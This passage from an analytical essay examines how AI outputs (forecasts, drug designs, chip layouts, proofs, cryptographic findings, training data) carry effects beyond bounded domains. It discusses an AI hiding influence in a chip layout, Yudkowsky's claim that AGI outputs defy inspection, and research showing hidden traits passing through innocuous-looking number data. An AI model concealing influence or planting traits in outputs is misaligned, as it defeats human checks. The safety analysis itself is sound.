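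Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this in two steps. First, the training of their Predictor uses a fixed set of data, and nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. If people later observe those consequences, they can add them to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. Second, the Predictor treats the release of an answer as an event with effects of its own, so it can estimate what would happen if the system released a given answer. A probability q is self-consistent if

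q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here y is the event in question and x is the background information. Q is the Predictor's estimate, Q̃ is the answer the system releases, and "do" marks the release as an action. So q must equal the Predictor's estimate when that estimate accounts for the effects of releasing q. In the profit experiment, 10.5 satisfies the same condition.

A question may have several self-consistent answers or none. If there are several, a separate program, not the Predictor, chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, the program can release an answer that is close to self-consistent.

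In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) would remove the choice. Heitzig rejects counterfactual answers to questions like these because they assume that nobody reads the answer, which is false once somebody does. The oracle instead reports a range set by a fixed rule. In well-behaved cases, the range runs from what would happen without any information to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

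Heitzig leaves the oracle's influence in place, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would make itself true, and with no forecast her chance is 40%. One of Heitzig's rules gives a range that lies entirely between 10% and 40%. Another, which includes every self-fulfilling value, gives 10% to 90%, and hearing this leaves her with a chance of about 41%. The oracle has no discretion under either rule, but the rules produce very different answers, so whoever picks the rule takes over some of the choice about what to tell the founder.

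### Honest answers that do harm

An answer's effects also depend on who reads it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker who can both read an AI's advice. It proves that, in a broad class of such contests, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker work out his.

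In one simple example, a treasure is hidden in one of two places. A defender and an attacker each search one place, and they share the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each expects to get half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she expects three quarters, but if it tells both players, she is back to half. The AI is honest and on her side in both cases. In some games, it can help her by publishing only part of what it knows. In others, merely having a well-informed adviser makes her worse off, because the attacker expects her to know more and changes plans.

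The design by Bengio and colleagues includes a check on the effects of answers. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how likely certain harms are with and without it. If answering raises the likelihood of harm by more than a set amount, the system withholds the answer. The no-answer case resembles the do-nothing baseline in ARIA's harm formula, and the check requires predictions about the outside world.

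Their safety theorem covers less than this check attempts. It bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the check. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small for harms that would require many coordinated errors. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes from lack of data, and it does not establish that the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. If the data contained too little about long-term toxicity, the Predictor could honestly rate a dangerous drug as safe, and the check would let the answer through.

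## Products and designs that leave the factory or laboratory

An oracle's answer affects the world through the people who read it, whereas a drug or a chip can affect people who don't know that an AI helped to make it. Factories and laboratories can release products, which are particular physical objects such as a bottle of pills, and designs, which are the information people need to make such objects, like the structure of the molecule in the pills.

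A product eventually runs out or wears out, and its maker can often recall it. If a batch of pills contains the wrong ingredient, the company can look up which pharmacies received it and recall the unused pills. A design is much harder to withdraw because anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing, and strangers in other countries can build from it, perhaps with cheaper materials than the laboratory intended.

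Copying also makes small risks add up. Suppose that every chip built to a certain design has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident. If people build N of them, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

For 100 chips, this probability is about 10⁻⁴, the threshold in ARIA's example formula, and for ten million chips it is over 99.99%. The factory's operators know how many chips they make, but not how many other people will make from the same design. The calculation also assumes that chips fail independently, which is optimistic. Unlike a cracked joint, which affects one chip, a design error is in every copy and might make them all fail on the same day.

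A virus is both at once, since it is a physical object that carries its own design and makes its own copies.

### Conformity and safety in use

A product that conforms to its description can still be unsafe in use, meaning that it injures people who use it in the ways one would expect. Many pregnant women took thalidomide around 1960. The tablets contained the drug on the label, and the drug itself caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

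A proof about a plant usually shows only that its products conform to their specification, because the plant's model usually covers nothing beyond the loading bay. Suppose the model of an automated drug laboratory covers its robots, ingredients and temperatures. A verifier can check the requirement "every tablet contains between 59 and 61 milligrams of the compound", because the model includes everything the requirement mentions. It can't check "no patient suffers liver damage" unless the model also covers patients' livers, the other medicines they take, and the possibility that they forget they have taken the day's tablet and take another.

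A proof of conformity therefore gives only the δ term in the bound δ + η for a domain with channel closure. The η term has to come from evidence about safety in use.

Even conformity to a specification is hard to prove for a physical object, because the proof is about a description of the object. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, asked how anyone could know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine", with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by a co-author of the original framework, proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would then also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

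Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known kind of attack, a program repeatedly reads the same row of a memory chip until electrical disturbance changes the data in the next row. This violates a usual assumption of proofs about software, that memory keeps what the program stored there.

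### Judging an output by inspecting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that inspecting each output before it leaves would not make up for the gaps in a proof if the outputs came from an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is roughly an AI that can match or beat people at any intellectual task. His argument is claim 29 in a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argued that the effects of an AGI's outputs depend on the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand, so people can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

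Claim 30 concerns "pivotal acts", Yudkowsky's term for actions big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, the AI's plan must depend on something about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all the plan's results. He adds that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain. Elsewhere in the list, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered.

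Most AI systems in bounded domains do not attempt anything like a pivotal act, so claim 30 has little bearing on them, but claim 29 applies even to ordinary outputs. For example, a chemist may not be able to tell from a new molecule's structure that it will cause liver damage in one patient in a thousand.

Another way to check an output is to try it on a small scale and watch what happens. Drug regulators, for example, look at how a molecule affected a small number of people under supervision, rather than relying on its structure alone. This works if the harm appears soon, affects a fair share of the people exposed, and stops when they stop taking the drug. It would be a dangerous way to find out whether a new virus is contagious, because the virus could spread beyond the trial. It could also fail if an AI had designed the output to cause harm only after the trial.

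In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, argued that Yudkowsky's view of checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. His reason was that in practical research and development, verification is much easier than generation in almost every field. A hard sudoku, for example, takes hours to solve but a minute to check.

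*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* replies that such examples come from problems people picked because the answers are easy to check. Its counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter on the post answered that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program, and can send back one that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one.

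That advice is good for a factory, whose managers can refuse any design their verifier can't handle and lose only some clever designs. It doesn't help with an output that looks obviously fine and isn't. Secure software, which came up in the same discussion, is easier to write than to verify. Defenders of checking replied that once someone points out a flaw, other people can usually confirm it quickly, so a second AI could search for flaws in the first one's work. This would catch many flaws, but a search that finds none proves that none exist only if it was exhaustive.

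Faults are often harder to spot in physical products than in software. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* predicts that researching any ordinary household product, such as a keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would usually reveal a fault that the owner hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't see such faults, makers have little reason to fix them. One example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows air from the room outdoors and so draws warm air in through the gaps around doors and windows. A commenter found instead that researching popular products mostly turned up clever features. Either way, buyers can't learn everything that matters about a product by looking at it in a shop.

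Checking a design is easier than inventing it when someone can state the required property exactly and the checker has access to everything the property depends on. Mathematical proofs and the arithmetic of a chip meet both conditions. A drug meets neither, because "safe" has no exact definition for a medicine and a checker would have to gather the relevant facts from thousands of patients. Patients with a fatal disease, for example, will accept side effects that nobody would accept from a headache pill.

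### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Laboratories can order DNA in whatever sequence they need, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Vaccines and cancer treatments depend on DNA synthesis, but it can also produce pathogens. To address this risk, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that DNA synthesis machines should not run without a proof of safety, and that AI systems for biochemistry should make only what is provably safe for humans.

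Dalrymple and colleagues included a version of this among their examples of guaranteed safe AI. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the AI would have to verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The specification also requires the system to accept sequences with beneficial uses, because otherwise a system that refused every order would satisfy it.

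Dickson objected that nobody can build such a model, because predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. Dickson concluded that "we should not expect provably-safe DNA synthesis machines". The task is arguably even harder, because "harmful applications" depend on what people do with the material, and a perfect simulation of the body would not include their intentions.

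*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee doesn't need exact predictions. A model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value, and engineers can rely on that limit if it is correct. Likewise, nobody has to predict how often a patient will cough. It would be enough to rule out entry into human cells, which every viral infection requires. The system would treat a sequence as dangerous if it might make such entry possible.

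Because of this caution, the system would also reject useful sequences, including some gene therapies. The response concedes that the full plan was too hard for the technology of the time. It also covers only infection, while the specification by Dalrymple and colleagues includes toxic substances.

A narrower property is much easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues also list making DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model. The machine only has to compare each order with a list and refuse anything that matches. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes a way to do this on a large scale. Cryptography lets the system find matches between an order and a database of hazards without disclosing anything else about either. Laboratories with permission to work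 on a listed hazard can present a certificate.

Dickson's objection therefore applies strongly to a bound on the risk of every sequence, but only weakly to a machine that rejects listed pathogens. A proof about such a machine would again establish a kind of conformity, in this case that the machine follows the list. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list and keep revising it, since the same paper predicts that people will eventually be able to engineer new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

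### Rentosertib, from the laboratory to Phase 3

A new drug has to pass a series of checks that other people make after the AI system's output has left its domain. Drug-design software can propose toxic molecules, so the molecules it suggests are only candidates. Rentosertib, for example, is a candidate treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. Existing medicines slow the disease but don't stop it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that promotes scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks it.

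In the laboratory, researchers could test whether the molecule blocked TNIK and whether it reduced scarring in animals. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the molecule reduced scarring in several organs. It took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a candidate. The results were encouraging but far from conclusive, because earlier targets for the same disease had not led to effective treatments in patients.

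Phase 1 trials could test whether people tolerate the drug and how their bodies absorb and clear it. One involved 78 healthy people, who tolerated it reasonably well. But healthy volunteers have no lung scarring to treat, so the trial couldn't show whether the drug works.

The next stage, Phase 2a, was the first to test the drug in people with the disease. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported a trial of 71 patients in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of roughly equal size, which took 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day, or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the patients stayed on their usual medicines. The trial could therefore reveal harmful drug combinations that laboratory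 researchers might never have thought to test.

The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. But each group had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group that runs from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6, so the trial couldn't establish whether patients on placebo were getting worse.

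The figures also changed between announcements. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, which covered the company's first summary of the results, put the placebo group's fall at 62.3 millilitres. By the time the paper came out, the drug's apparent advantage had shrunk from about 161 millilitres to about 119. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though patients on the highest single dose reported some improvement in their coughing.

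Serious side effects from the treatment were uncommon and occurred at similar rates across groups. A model of the laboratory would contain no variable for liver toxicity or diarrhoea, which the researchers, quoted in Drug Discovery and Development, gave as the usual reasons for stopping treatment.

A trial of this size can't rule out even fairly common side effects. If a side effect affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, after a trial with no cases among n patients taking the drug.

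| Patients who took the drug without a case | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 18 (about one group in the trial) | 15% |
| 53 (about all three groups on the drug) | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Phase 3 trials are larger and usually longer than earlier trials, which lets researchers confirm a benefit and detect less common harms. Xu and colleagues had called for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it describes as the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Even if the drug succeeds, a side effect that affects one patient in ten thousand will probably be found only after the drug is on sale.

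Testing rentosertib has already taken much longer than inventing it. The drug existed by February 2023, when the US Food and Drug Administration gave it a special status for treatments of rare diseases, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. More than three and a half years passed between then and the first Phase 3 patient, over twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the molecule took. Faster AI could shorten the search further, but it can't make side effects that take ten years to develop in a patient's liver appear sooner.

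### A chip layout

The strongest checks on a chip come before manufacturing. Engineers describe what the chip should compute, then decide where each part goes on the silicon and how the wires connect the parts. Google has used an AI system for some of this placement work on several generations of its AI chips. The system may produce an arrangement no engineer would have thought of, but this matters less than it would for a drug, because software can compare the result with the engineers' description.

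A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. A computer that tried a billion billion pairs every second would need about ten trillion years to test them all. A proof can cover every pair at once by showing that the circuit is logically equivalent to a correct description of addition. Tegmark and Omohundro note that chip designers were routinely using automated provers by 2000. Other programs check that the wires are far enough apart and that signals arrive on time. Factories then test the finished chips, since a speck of dust can cause a defect even when the design is perfect.

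These checks are very good at finding errors like the one discovered in 1994 in Intel's Pentium processor, which got certain divisions wrong. They are weaker against harms that the description leaves out. In 2018, researchers revealed that many processors could leak passwords through tiny differences in timing, even though they computed their results correctly. The chips met a description that covered what they should compute but not what an attacker could learn from how long they took. By then billions of devices used the design idea, and makers mostly had to rely on software updates that slowed some devices down.

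An AI might also hide something in its choice of layout, since a vast number of layouts pass the same tests. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which leaves it a single bit of influence. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers could limit how much choice the AI has, for instance by asking for the layout with the shortest total wiring and breaking ties by a fixed rule. However, proving that a large layout has the shortest possible wiring is generally impractical.

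The chip's future uses are much less certain than the drug's. Rentosertib has a stated purpose, a dose and a group of patients, so researchers can design a trial around them. A general-purpose processor could end up in a hearing aid, a missile or a data centre, and its effects depend mostly on software that may not exist yet. No factory test evaluates all these uses and effects the way a clinical trial evaluates a drug.

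Some researchers would design hardware that limits some of its later uses. Tegmark and Omohundro propose processors that will not run any program without a proof that it follows certain rules. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted place or for a limited time, or that someone can slow down or switch off remotely. A verifier could check such properties before the chip leaves the factory. These properties restrict who can use the chip, where and when, but someone using it within those limits could still do harm.

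### What a maker answers for after sale

Once a product is on sale, the law can make its maker pay for harm that earlier checks missed. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

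A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is safety in use, a device that matches its maker's blueprint exactly can still be defective if the blueprint was bad. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, which other products they might use with it, and whether it can keep learning after sale.

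The directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from an update under the maker's control or from the maker's failure to supply an update needed for safety. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

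The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts a digital file that directs a machine to make an object, such as a 3D-printing file, as a product, but not information as such. A company that sells a faulty file for a bicycle brake may therefore be liable for a resulting crash, while a laboratory that publishes the structure of a molecule would generally not be liable under the directive for what others make from it. Electricity also counts as a product.

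The directive makes some allowance for how hard it is for an injured person to investigate a complex product. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This could be important to someone injured by an AI system whose decisions even its makers struggle to explain.

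The maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. Member states may restrict this defence in certain circumstances, but where it applies, the patient bears the cost of an unforeseeable side effect. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

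The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If a faulty chip in a heart monitor injures a patient, both the maker of the monitor and the maker of the chip may have to pay. A chip that works correctly when it guides a missile to its target isn't defective, so its maker owes nothing under these rules. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the wages that workers lose when a factory closes because its electricity became too expensive.

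## Findings, proofs, data and code that leave the laboratory

A theorem doesn't count as a product under the EU directive, and it is hard to imagine one injuring anybody. An AI that only proves theorems might therefore be the easiest kind to confine to a bounded domain. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The AI can only add facts to a library, and only once the prover accepts them. They write that it would never face "actions that would meaningfully influence the real world".

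The library is meant to help automate proofs about software, which take highly specialised labour even for simple properties. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do this with AI systems too weak to be dangerous. Their system would work through the whole literature of mathematics and computer science, with one model translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and another trying to prove them. If a proof succeeds and the formal statement is as useful for proving other results as the original was, the translation was probably right, and the models learn from it. Because the AI would study only this literature, it would know little about the outside world and have less scope to seek power there.

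This is a fairly convincing argument about what the AI might attempt, but the library will influence the world as soon as people use it, as planned. The prover establishes that each fact is true, not that it is safe for people to know. For example, the usual way to prove the statement "there is a procedure that finds the secret key of this cipher in at most a billion steps" is to write down the procedure and show that it works, so the library would then contain a working attack. In the bound δ + η, a theorem prover reduces only δ, which here is the chance of a false entry.

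### Attacks on cryptography

In 2026, AI systems began to find attacks of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a standard, and it was withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum pointed out that the process was less hurried than this suggests, because Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. Experts had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of their review. Nobody depended on it yet, so the finding probably had only benefits.

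The results that followed in November concerned standards that people had already begun to adopt. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the lattice point nearest a given spot is easy on graph paper but apparently very hard in hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore based several new standards on lattices. These standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern makes the cryptography more efficient but might also help an attacker.

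On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattices, which came from unreleased Claude models, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported. The most prominent is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members had seen the results two weeks earlier, published an evaluation the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, ignoring smaller factors, as

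n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed possible. To see the difference, set poly(k) to 1 and use logarithms to base 2. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the formula's value from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an exponential cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

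The standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k, which makes this less alarming than it would be if they increased n. The ignored factors are also enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation than this and are still far beyond anyone's reach.

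CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support and to make schemes easy to replace. NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to move faster. The batch of correct proofs slightly reduced confidence in one kind of cryptography, but some of its other results strengthen the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

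### Findings that stay secret

Other findings remain unpublished. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also replacing their own cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

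The announcement was only a few sentences saying that a weakness existed, without the details, but it was itself an output with large downstream effects, some of them on people who had never heard of the AI. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, describes a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and says that Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer methods. According to its unnamed sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant findings.

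Secrecy also causes problems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't say which encryption is weak, while the experts who could explain the situation keep quiet. Soghoian argues that the lack of solid information has caused panic, that making major upgrades in a panic is expensive, and that telling AI companies to stop such research is unwise and won't work.

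A weakness in a cipher can also harm people who used it in the past. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. Someone who sent a confidential message in 2015 can't retroactively encrypt it with a better cipher. They are protected only if nobody hostile learns of the weakness, and the theorem prover's guarantee doesn't affect whether that happens.

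The harm attributable to the finding depends on the do-nothing baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI stress that the weaknesses have always existed, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If an adversary would have found the same weakness next year, an early warning is very valuable and the AI is responsible for little of the eventual damage, but the discovery looks much worse if nobody would have found it for fifty years. To apply ARIA's harm formula to a theorem, a world model would have to predict what every other mathematician and AI system will discover.

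None of this tests the design that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. The Claude models were not confined to a theorem prover and knew a great deal about the outside world, and the researchers were deliberately testing what they could do in cryptography. The case shows only that correct mathematics can have serious consequences, which would also be true of mathematics from a confined prover. If the prover works through all of computer science, it will come across the theory of cryptography, and an attack in its library would be as useful to a criminal as one that Claude found.

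### Effects on mathematicians

AI-generated proofs also affect the people who would otherwise have found them. In October 2026, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, mostly graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions. The main question, quoted in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), was whether their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". About 70% said it had decreased and 9% said it had increased. In addition, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated, while 76% thought a tenured job would be harder to get.

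DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the MIT mathematics department survey, says that more than half of those who use AI in their research don't like doing so, yet over 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of respondents spend $200 a month, mostly for fear of falling behind.

The survey is better evidence that many young mathematicians are discouraged than of how many will leave. It began as a small questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents reported a change in their own odds, which could mean a fall from 90% to 85% or from 50% to zero. Graduate students also have other reasons to doubt that they will find academic jobs. But almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and later answers might well have been gloomier.

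DeepTech's account of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, shows why losing early-career mathematicians could matter. In November, after about six weeks of work, the Anthropic number theorist Levent Alpöge and Claude proved a more general statement that implies the hypothesis. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Software confirmed every line, but people had not yet understood the argument. Around the same day, an Italian mathematician who had spent almost 12 years on the problem hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript. Someone still has to turn the Lean proof into ideas that other people can use, and early-career mathematicians would be obvious candidates.

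In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful. They expect the profession to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. Mathematicians would interpret AI-generated results and repair the existing literature, and universities would hire on the basis of talks and discussion as well as papers. This sounds attractive, but it depends on universities changing quickly enough to keep the mathematicians who would do this work.

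Another downstream effect is congestion in peer review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They limited each author to five papers and required a video of an author explaining the work. They also made submissions public, partly so that reviewers could use AI without breaching confidentiality. STOC's public list nevertheless contains 1,665 papers.

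If each paper needed three readers, each of the 99 committee members would have to read about 50 papers. Other reviewers help, and some of the growth in submissions presumably reflects real progress. But correct papers also take time to review. No single submission causes the overload, so every proof would pass a specification applied to each one separately.

### False discoveries at an autonomous laboratory

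A theorem prover keeps false theorems out of its library, but no program can check a claim about a physical material as conclusively. The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows how mistakes can leave a confined system. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

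The laboratory started with compounds that computer calculations suggested ought to be stable. Software trained on the scientific literature proposed a recipe for each, and robots mixed the powders and heated them. The laboratory then passed X-rays through the product, and another program interpreted the pattern to identify the compound. If too little of the target was present, the software tried a different recipe.

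In 2024, Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues argued in *PRX Energy* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated interpretation of the X-ray patterns unreliable and concluded that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted. For example, if a crystal contains equal numbers of two metals, the calculation might place them in strict alternation, but in the furnace they may scatter at random over the same positions. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a program that considers only the ordered one will report a success.

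The A-Lab's team replied that a human expert could analyse the samples better, but that they had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did make compounds without human help, but a weaker defence of the claim that the compounds were new. Neither the prediction nor the check accounted for disorder, so the check was likely to miss the prediction's mistakes. The laboratory could have met a specification such as "report a compound only if the analysis program confirms it" every time and still published the same errors.

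A false discovery can spread further than a faulty sample, which stays in the laboratory. Other chemists may spend months trying to reproduce the material, databases may list it as known, and software that learns recipes from the literature may learn the wrong one. In this case specialists noticed the error quickly, partly because the claim was famous. An autonomous laboratory that released thousands of modest claims a month would attract less scrutiny for each.

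### Hidden traits in harmless-looking data

Data can affect a recipient even when it contains no errors and looks meaningless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called "subliminal learning". They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher trained to behave badly made some students give harmful advice.

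The effect generally required the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning that both began with the same internal weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that makes the teacher love owls, and let J describe how the model's number predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's number predictions then differ from the base model's by JΔ_T. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small training step to reduce its squared error in imitating those predictions, its own weights change by

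Δ_S = c JᵀJΔ_T

where c is a positive constant. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = c‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and moves towards it whenever the love of owls affects the numbers at all. A student with a different base model organises its weights differently, so Δ_T has no particular meaning for it.

The calculation covers one small step, and ordinary training takes many. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in models whose weights are public. LoRA is a training method that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a correction to them. The correction's "rank" determines how complex it can be. In one experiment, they trained a student model on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before this training,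 the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training lowered this to 1% at rank 2, but raised it to about 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights in the ordinary way, subliminal learning disappeared.

The instructions at the top of the conversation mattered just as much. At rank 32, removing a standard introduction that the student had seen during training cut the figure from 50% to 13%. With a different introduction in both training and testing, it reached almost 98% at rank 8. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't tell why Cloud and colleagues found the effect so reliably on that service.

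This makes an accidental transfer less likely than the first results suggested. Somebody who wanted to hide a trait in data could still search for settings that work, a danger Nief and colleagues mention. The same file may be harmless to one recipient's model and change the behaviour of another's, depending on which base model each recipient uses and how they train it. An inspector checking data as it leaves a bounded domain could therefore read every number and find nothing wrong.

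### Model collapse

Large quantities of AI-generated data can also degrade later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained successively on each other's output reflect the original data less and less accurately. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its text to train the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this "model collapse" mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

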